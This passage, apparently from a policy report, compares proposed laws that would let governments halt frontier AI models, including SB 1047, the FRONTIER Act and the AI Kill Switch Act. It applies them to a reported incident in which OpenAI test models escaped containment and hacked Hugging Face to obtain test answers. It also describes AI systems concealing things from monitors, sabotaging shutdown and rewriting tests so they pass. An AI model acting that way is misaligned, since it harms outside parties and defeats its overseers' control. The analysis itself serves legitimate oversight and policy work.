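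In the Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not single out the shutdown duty or the injunction. His objection applies equally to ARI's emergency power, which has the same computing threshold.

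Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, the following year. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state halt a model.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The government could use a halting power against Anthropic, the developer hit by the June export controls. Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. Anthropic confirmed that day that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

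The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court (in Washington, DC, according to The News International) to block the release or use of a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Politico's report that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

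As reported, that list is narrower than SB 1047's, which also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Commerce apparently could not petition over a model that could help someone make nerve gas, even though the danger to the public would be similar. The reported power also does not extend to training. ARI's order could stop a training run, whereas Anthropic's draft concerns models that somebody is about to release or is already using.

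According to Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Anthropic's plan would require Commerce to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. A judge who was unsure which experts were right would have to decide between them, whereas under ARI's plan the judge could accept the government's view as reasonable. If the evidence was evenly balanced, the government would probably lose under Anthropic's plan.

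The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not issuing the order. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the judge would first have to find an imminent risk of mass injury or enormous damage. But the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress left it out on purpose. A California judge applying SB 1047 would have started with a presumption in favour of the public.

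Commerce would rely heavily on the evaluators for its evidence. They would register with the department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator if the fee did not depend on the result. Commerce could not license evaluators or set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, which is also the longest a halt could last under ARI's plan without the government going to court.

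Advocates' most serious charge was that the draft would leave the government with less power to stop a model than it already had. Stanciuc reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim adds that the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", concluded that it would probably make a court order restricting a frontier model harder to get than under existing law.

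Anthropic's June policy paper, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for legal authority to block or deter the release of a dangerous model "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". The company told reporters that the draft bill represented the paper's proposals, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). If Calvin is right about existing law, the bill conflicts with the paper's call for greater authority.

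Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave a fuller answer within days, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino called the power to halt a model substantial and said the law should guard against its abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard". He also accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government could never use the power when needed. He offered to keep discussing the burden of proof but did not promise to lower it.

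Cimino said the figures for deaths and damage came directly from California law, although he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. The figures do come from SB 53, but that law uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for and report on, so a high figure there means less paperwork. In Anthropic's draft, they would determine when a judge could stop a model. The court could not act on a danger to 40 people, even if the evidence were overwhelming.

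Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised a revision to make it clearer that states could still regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. A state could then presumably revive the main duty in SB 1047.

He also said the court procedure would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. That answers part of Calvin's charge, since Commerce could still do what it did in June. But it weakens the protection against abuse that Cimino was defending, since an official with a weak case could use export controls instead of going to court.

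Cimino compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He also noted that workplace law is faster than the comparison implies. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a judge can issue an order restraining an imminent danger before the employer receives notice, though the order lasts at most five days. Neither Hashim nor Stanciuc mentions an equivalent in Anthropic's draft. Federal judges can generally issue temporary orders of this kind, but a requirement to decide every question without deference would make it harder to issue one within hours.

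Mowshowitz wanted the government to take the model down first and argue afterwards. He thought the government's improvised action in June had damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. He preferred a formal power that the company could quickly challenge in court, which is close to what ARI had proposed two months earlier.

### Three days of halt or three days of delay

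Whether a halt should wait for a court depends largely on how bad the harm could be. Suppose that halting a company's main model costs $50 million a day and that a court would need three days to decide. Halting immediately then costs $150 million. If the feared harm is $1 billion, the minimum in Anthropic's draft, that cost is justified only if the chance of the harm occurring within the three days is above 15%. If the feared harm is $100 billion, a chance above 0.15% is enough. The example is invented and leaves out lives, but it helps explain why Cimino and Mowshowitz disagree. The larger the disaster people have in mind, the less willing they will be to wait for a judge to review the evidence.

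A faster court would make the choice less important, because it would shorten both mistaken halts and dangerous delays. Congress could require a judge to be on call for such cases, as some courts already do for urgent warrants.

Under ARI's design, the main risk is that an official alone could wrongly impose a halt of up to 72 hours, or longer if the government goes to court and the judge takes time to rule. Under SB 1047, a developer could have taken up to three days to report an incident, and a dangerous model could have kept running during that time and for the day or so needed to get a restraining order. Anthropic's draft risks a longer delay because an evaluator could take three days to report the danger, and Commerce would then have to prepare a detailed case and prove it to a judge before a halt.

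## How do the emergency orders in bills before Congress compare with the advocates' drafts?

On 23 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives announced two bills that, like RAAIA, would let a cabinet secretary halt an AI model before having to defend the decision. Both are narrower than RAAIA because they wouldn't let officials seize machines or close the whole industry with a single order. But the FRONTIER Act would generally keep the dispute out of court for up to 45 days, whereas ARI wants the government to go to court within three days.

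### The finding behind a FRONTIER Act order

Under section 8 of Obernolte's bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The feared harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute to that harm in one of these ways:

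- It gives help, not publicly available elsewhere, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The figures are the same as in Anthropic's draft, but the list of dangers is longer and includes chemical weapons.

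The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the disaster is a year away. A model that could already help amateurs make a pathogen would probably qualify, even if nobody had tried to use it that way. The bill also sets no minimum probability for the disaster. It requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, and a Secretary could reasonably call a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths material.

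The single-incident requirement could cause more trouble. If a model stole $1,000 from each of two million people, the total loss would be $2 billion, but lawyers could argue over whether that was one incident or two million. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the Secretary could not use section 8 to stop the armed forces from using a model lawfully, however dangerous the use.

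Much of the evidence would come from independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to check developers' safety work. If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk and had inadequate safeguards, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would not have to act on the referral.

Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier. The Secretary could issue an order to any developer whose model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, but might learn of danger at a smaller company only from the company itself. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents.

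The bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a disaster unless they committed wilful misconduct. That immunity does not expressly cover lawsuits by developers over false alarms, so a nervous verifier might see more legal risk in raising an alarm than in keeping quiet. But a verifier that approved an unsafe model could lose its licence.

Before making the finding for a longer order, the Secretary would have to apply any methods the department had published for judging such risks and put the results in writing. If the department had published none, the Secretary would not have to prepare a technical assessment. The Secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official appointed by the Secretary, but could ignore the advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill does little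 to set up the office that would run the scheme. That weakness could be serious in an emergency, when the Secretary would need experts who could read the test results quickly.

### Forty-five days before a judge

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would require only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip both by explaining in writing why the danger left no time for them.

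Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The company has until 11 March to request an expedited hearing, and if it waits until the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, five days after that deadline, so the Secretary must issue a final order by then or let the company resume. A final order issued on 15 April would last 90 days, until 14 July. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but would have to make a new finding for each renewal based on the facts at that time.

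A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary could conduct the hearing, so the company would be arguing its case before the department that had halted its model. The bill partly offsets this by putting the burden of proof on the Secretary and requiring the Secretary to show the company all the information behind the order. But the Secretary would need only "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If a court read it that way here, the Secretary could win the hearing without showing that the danger was more likely than not.

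No court could review or stay a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the company might never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. If the halt cost the company $50 million a day, it would lose $2.25 billion over that period, and section 8 offers no compensation. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill would have compensated innocent parties.

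The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A company could therefore go to court at once to argue that the law denies it a fair hearing. It is less clear whether the company could argue that the law is valid but that a particular order violated its rights. The Supreme Court has often been reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, which would help the company.

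After a final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The judge could overturn the order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Under that standard, a judge mainly asks whether the official considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, so the Secretary could defend an order much more easily than under Anthropic's draft, which bars the judge from deferring to the government.

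The same test applies to a stay. Courts ordinarily grant one when a company will probably win and would suffer serious harm while waiting. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act would instead require the judge to find the order unlawful before suspending it, so the company would probably have to remain shut down until the judge had ruled on the whole case.

Some of the bill's other protections are better than those in the advocates' drafts. Each order would have to state what would end it and describe the fix, if one was possible. The company could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts, a rule missing from ARI's blueprint. The relevant committees of Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

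### What an order could cover

The Secretary could restrict some uses of a model without banning them all. For example, an order might bar anonymous users from asking about virology, or allow a company to run a model only on machines cut off from the internet. The company could then keep most of its business while it dealt with the danger.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise, a developer could retrain a halted model slightly, rename it and put it back on sale. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them continue, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

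Each order would have to name the developer and the models, so shutting down the whole industry would take a separate order for each company, based on the facts about that company. The bill gives the Secretary no power to take or delete weights, or to occupy a data centre.

Anyone who violated an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A wilful violator could also face up to ten years in prison, whereas RAAIA would have made ten years the minimum.

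### The halts that already happen

ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. If true, this would strengthen the case for a statute with a written trigger. The claim that the criteria are unspecified is well supported. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the present arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models the unpublished framework covers. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, ARI contrasted this with banking, where outside auditors know what counts as a violation.

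The formal policy is much milder. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the framework is voluntary and does not let the government block a launch.

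In June, the Commerce Department instead imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the department acted after researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The Cato Institute called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and concluded that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation.

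The claim that the government "regularly" prevents releases is harder to confirm. The Anthropic episode is the clearest public case, and one case does not establish a habit. But informal delays are hard to detect, because a company that postpones a launch while officials test its model has formally chosen to wait. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford also wrote that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise government approval, which they treated as the administration's existing approach. ARI is therefore probably right that officials can hold back releases without a published standard, though nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how often they do.

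The FRONTIER Act tries to end such improvised halts. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a company's frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the company could sue immediately. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would leave the export controls available. RAAIA's published provisions do not similarly restrict the government's other powers.

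Whether the clause applies depends on the government's reason for acting. If Commerce restricted a model because it might help someone carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, the clause would apply. If the department said it only wanted to keep American technology away from a rival country, the company would have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. That could be difficult if officials had put little in writing.

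The clause would do even less about quiet pressure. Calling a request unenforceable does not help a company that complied because it feared losing a government contract. The company would probably have to sue the same officials whose goodwill it was trying to keep.

### Trahan's revised version

Trahan's later revision keeps a power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let stronger state laws stand, whereas the July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Their comparison mentions no changes to the length of an emergency order, the hearing or the rule that makes section 8 the only federal route, so the details above are from the July text.

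### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require large AI companies to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

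Lawmakers announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill's text has a drafting date of 13 July, so the sponsors probably wrote most of it before the disclosure.

The Secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of the following would count:

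- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

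Lieu said the legislation was needed to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill could do that for a system that resists control, because the Secretary could act as soon as the system hid something from its monitors, before anyone was hurt. It is much weaker against misuse by people. If a model gave a terrorist instructions for making a pathogen when asked, there might be no covered incident until ten people had died. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act before then.

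The part about unintended goals is very broad. Suppose a programming assistant is asked to fix a fault but instead rewrites the test so that it no longer detects the fault. A lawyer could argue that the assistant pursued a goal nobody intended, although the worst result might be a few lost hours for a programmer. The bill's main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Shutting down a whole service over one altered test would clearly fail that requirement.

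The bill also gives the Secretary milder options to consider when writing the rules for companies' shutdown equipment, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version would help a hospital that depended on the model, provided that version was safe. The rules would also have to take account of the risk to critical infrastructure, which would be much more serious under Sobel's proposed power to close whole data centres.

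After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records of its activity, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance. RAAIA would have allowed officials to destroy software in a declared emergency, which could destroy evidence investigators need to find out what went wrong.

The bill covers systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. At $2 an hour for a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a model as large as today's could eventually fall below $100 million and outside the law. The Secretary would have to update the definition every year, which could correct this.

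To be covered, a company would also need at least $500 million in revenue from such systems in the previous year, and would have to offer them to others through an online service or something similar. These conditions would initially exclude a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model but no sales, and a company that only published model weights for others to download.

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, whereas SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours. The Secretary could order a shutdown sooner if a whistleblower or victim reported the incident, but could not count on the company's report arriving in time.

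### An order with no end date

A company that received a shutdown order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would remain in force during that time. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order. The bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer, so it could reach a judge much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. The bill also does not forbid the court from granting a stay.

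But the order would have no expiry date, and the bill contains no procedure for lifting it once the company has fixed the problem. If the company accepts the order as justified and spends four months repairing the model, its 60 days to petition will have passed before it asks to resume. It could ask the Secretary to withdraw the order and might be able to sue over a refusal, but the bill has no criteria for that decision.

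| Text | When the halt would end by itself | When a judge could first intervene |
|---|---|---|
| RAAIA | After two or six months without the President, depending on whose account is right | Probably at once, under general law |
| ARI's blueprint | After 72 hours, unless the government went to court | When the government went to court; ARI leaves open whether the company could go sooner |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | After 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, unless renewed | After a final order, except for constitutional claims against the law itself |
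| AI Kill Switch Act | Never | At once |

A drafter could easily combine the better features of the two congressional bills by giving Lieu's order an end date or by letting companies challenge a provisional FRONTIER order in court. The second change would protect companies more, because a 45-day limit does little to help a firm that should never have received the order.

A company that defied an order under the Kill Switch Act could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing, but nobody would go to prison. A company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million a day, so paying the fine might cost it less than shutting down. The Attorney General could also ask a court to compel compliance, and that threat would probably matter more than the fine.

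The bill also contains a strange exception for violations caused by a "technical defect", which would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovering them. That is sensible for a late form or a faulty log. But a company whose shutdown switch failed during an emergency might also claim the exception, even though the purpose of the law is to make sure the switch works.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

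The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary an ordinary power to block releases and emergency powers to halt models. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), described "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If the final bill keeps the word "immediate", its standard for emergency orders could be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's. The published descriptions do not include a maximum length for an order or a way to challenge one in court. The emergency power would probably take effect long before the bill put government evaluators inside AI companies, so the Secretary would at first have to rely on other sources to identify which models to stop.

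Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act relies mainly on permits, with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues mention no separate emergency order. Refusing a permit would keep a dangerous model off the market, but it would not necessarily stop the company from training it or using it internally. If a model proved dangerous after release, the government would have to suspend the permit, possibly after a hearing.

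Senator Sanders's proposal on superintelligence is a standing ban, not an emergency power. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator Kennedy was also preparing a kill switch bill, but senators did not expect any of the proposals to move soon.

### Supporters and critics

The FRONTIER Act won qualified support from some safety groups. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on outside auditing of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Purser praised the auditing rules and said the sponsors had improved the bill after substantial feedback. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, welcomed the fact that the sponsors took only seven weeks to turn part of a 269-page discussion draft into a bill.

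ARI was more reserved. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected that the July bill would override state protections and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. That second gap also weakens the emergency power, because employees may know about a dangerous model before any verifier does, and smaller developers would not have a verifier at all.

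On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations, including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to senators with their minimum demands for a federal law. They demanded binding government safety standards, compulsory independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further, but not an emergency halt power. The revised FRONTIER Act would still fall short because it has no binding federal standards, while the SAFE AI Act appears to meet all three demands.

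These groups' support does not show that they wrote the bills. Beyer said he and his colleagues were still asking unnamed "experts and safety leaders" for advice on the SAFE AI Act. No public evidence shows that the Center for AI Policy's model bills influenced any of the four. A shared power to act before a hearing is weak evidence of influence, since American law already contains such powers. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline immediately if safety requires it.

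Hashim called Anthropic's rival draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. But the draft requires a judge to act first, which would protect a company from the FRONTIER Act's most troubling feature, a 45-day halt that no court can review.

Free-market critics worry more about approval before release than about emergency orders. The James Madison Institute, which preferred the existing voluntary tests, warned that a government might begin by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons and later demand that a company explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. That objection applies most directly to the MONITOR Act. It is weaker against section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, because a Secretary who disliked a model's politics would still have to connect the model to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

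The Cato Institute's criticism of current practice gives some support to that section. Cato considers the informal system worse in some ways than a formal licence, because companies can hardly dispute decisions made under it. Written reasons, an expiry date and a ban on other routes would answer part of that complaint, though this doesn't mean Cato wants the FRONTIER Act. Letting a judge review the first 45 days would answer more of the complaint.

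## How would the same incident be handled under each text?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left the test and broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the tests itself. If the five main texts had been in force, RAAIA would probably have allowed an emergency order. The AI Kill Switch Act probably would have too, though its exclusion for testing makes that less certain. It is less clear whether ARI's blueprint or the FRONTIER Act would have allowed one. ControlAI's amendment would not have.

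No official, court or drafter has applied any of these texts to the incident. The conclusions below about whether the incident meets a trigger, and the dates given for time limits, are interpretations of the wording.

### What happened, and when officials knew

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI (2026) later said its models had also got into four accounts on four other services. Neither company reported injuries, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

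The main dates come from the two companies' statements, chiefly OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team notices a model reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opens a security incident over its models' activity. It makes repairs and then resumes testing.
- **11 July:** The models break into Hugging Face's servers, and their access widens the next day.
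- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement. It does not know whose AI was responsible.
- **19 July:** An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation, and the company begins stopping the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its models to the attack.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its part in public.

Law enforcement therefore knew about the attack by 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Fox Business's *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. In its July statements, OpenAI does not mention telling any government body.

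Congress seems to have learned of the incident from the news. On 31 July the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter whose footnotes cite OpenAI's post and press reports (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). When Representative Casar later demanded information, OpenAI pointed him to a conference talk, its blog post and other published reports, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar.

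An emergency order would have been most useful before 19 July, while the models were still active inside OpenAI's network. But officials didn't know which company to send it to until 20 July, and orders under the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act must go to a particular company. RAAIA's power to stop the whole industry could have been used without identifying the company, but closing every laboratory to find one culprit would have been an extraordinary response to a theft of data.

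By 21 July, an order would mainly have made OpenAI's voluntary pause compulsory. That would still have had some value, because the company had already made repairs and resumed testing once that month, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

### Would the incident have met the trigger?

The incident would not meet the conditions in **ControlAI's amendment**. The minister could act only if a network protected by the British bill were compromised and something like large-scale disruption to essential services were reasonably likely. Neither company said that any of the affected machines were in Britain, and no essential service failed.

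The amendment also covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. The model mainly responsible for the incident was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. OpenAI distinguished it from the "pre-release" model, which suggests that Sol was already on sale, but the copies involved were running in a private test. Clement-Jones's version in the Lords would solve the problem with private models but not the other problems.

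Under the **RAAIA**, the Administrator could probably order an emergency halt, which requires "an imminent major security risk". The drafters gave cyberattacks and fully autonomous agents as examples of the threats they had in mind, and this incident involved both. OpenAI could reply that the risk was no longer imminent because it had stopped the tests. The Administrator could answer that OpenAI did not yet understand what had gone wrong.

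An order against OpenAI alone would be much easier to justify than one against the whole industry. In August, OpenAI warned that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable. An ambitious Administrator could cite that warning to support a general moratorium, although "soon" is a weaker claim than "imminent".

**ARI's blueprint might allow a halt for three days, but a longer one is less likely.** It requires every developer's safety plan to address five kinds of risk, including offensive cyber capability and autonomy (which includes loss of control). It also covers models that a company uses only internally. But it does not define the "severe harm" that an order requires, and the loss of some private data may not be enough. A judge asked to extend the order would want substantial evidence that severe harm was present or imminent.

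OpenAI could also argue that the emergency power does not apply. ARI intends it for dangers that the ordinary standards fail to anticipate, and a competent regulator would have anticipated that a hacking model might escape from a test. If that argument succeeded, the government might have to rely on ordinary penalties, though an incident report could still lead to a special examination of the company.

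Obernolte's **FRONTIER Act** would arguably apply. The conduct fits the bill's definition in two ways, because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm may be too small, because the Secretary of Commerce would need to find a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage.

The actual damage was far less than that. The bill's definition of property includes intangible property, so stolen data could count, but a fall in Hugging Face's share price could not.

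The Secretary could argue that the legal test concerns what the models might do next. Many developers download software and models from Hugging Face, so an intruder that tampered with those files could have spread the damage widely. OpenAI would answer that its models were looking for the solutions to a test and had shown no sign of attempting sabotage, and that it had shut the research model down.

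In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined state laws that require developers to report serious incidents and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this one. The hardest element to prove was that the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", because it had caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. A Secretary who wanted to halt a model would face a similar difficulty.

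Reporting would have been simpler under the FRONTIER Act, which makes any loss of control of a frontier model reportable, even if no harm results. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads that as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. On that reading, the Commerce Department would have learned of the incident from OpenAI but might have lacked the power to act on it.

The Secretary could probably defend a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. A final order would be harder to defend unless investigators found that the models could do far more damage than they had done.

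A narrow order would be the easiest to justify. The bill allows the Secretary to restrict a model only when specified safeguards are missing. OpenAI found in later experiments that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The Secretary could therefore have banned tests without such monitoring and left the commercial product alone.

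### Is an escape from a test still part of the test?

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens inside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. The Secretary of Homeland Security's authority to act on the incident would have depended mainly on whether this exclusion applied.

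OpenAI would argue that the exclusion applies because the whole episode was a test that went badly. Its models were working through a set of graded tasks, which is structured testing in any ordinary sense, and they broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. OpenAI could add that the exclusion has a sensible purpose, since companies would test their models less thoroughly if an alarming result could lead to a shutdown.

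The government would point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" that "simulates real-world conditions". Hugging Face's servers were outside OpenAI's control, the conditions there were real rather than simulated, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Courts often read a general phrase such as "other structured testing" in light of the specific example before it, so they should read this phrase as also requiring a controlled environment.

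The government has the better argument. Under OpenAI's reading, a developer could avoid the law by calling an experiment a test, however many strangers it harmed. The fairest result would exclude what the models did inside the test environment and count what they did outside it. The bill's text predates OpenAI's disclosure, so it is not evidence of what the sponsors thought about this case.

The events in May might make the argument unnecessary. According to OpenAI, models from that period reached the internet without permission during training rather than testing. If that was already a "covered incident", and the law treated the team's knowledge as the company's, OpenAI's 15-day reporting deadline would have passed by mid-June. The Secretary could then have learned of the problem about a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

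The government would also have to show that the bill covers this kind of incident. Nobody died, and no one has reported $100 million in damage, so the most likely category is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. OpenAI could argue that it intended the model to solve the test, and that only the method was wrong. But the bill's examples of lost control include a model that changes safety restrictions without authorisation, which concerns a model's method rather than its goal.

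The bill also may not apply to the research model, because it covers companies that sell access to their technology, and OpenAI did not offer this model to anyone. OpenAI's commercial models would probably make it a covered company, and the Secretary could then argue that the power extends to its other large models, but the definition does not make that clear.

### The clock from 21 July

Suppose that the trigger is met under every text and that an official serves an order at noon on Tuesday 21 July 2026. The dates below assume that OpenAI uses every available remedy immediately and that both models are large enough to be covered, although OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train them. For ControlAI's amendment, the dates also assume that the models are running in a British data centre.

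| Text | Who acts | What may be stopped | When the order first lapses | When someone else must first agree | Earliest release after a mistaken halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAIA | The Administrator | Frontier AI work at one company or all of them | 21 September 2026 | 21 September 2026 (the President) | When a court grants a stay; no fixed date |
| ControlAI's amendment | The Secretary of State | AI systems in British data centres, or whole data centres | Never | Never | When the minister relents or a court intervenes; no fixed date |
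| ARI's blueprint | A senior official named in the law | Training, internal use or release; recall of a model in service | Noon on 24 July, unless the government goes to court | When the court's time limit expires, on 7 August if it is two weeks | 24 July if the government does not go to court |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use or deployment of the named models | 4 September at the latest | Never | By 4 August, if the Secretary agrees to lift the order |
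| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Running the model and giving users access; training is not listed | Never | Never | By 26 July if the Secretary reconsiders, or sooner if a court grants a stay |

The RAAIA dates use the two-month limit given by Green-Lowe. If Chilson's six-month limit is right, the Administrator could act alone until 21 January 2027.

#### The longest halt without outside approval

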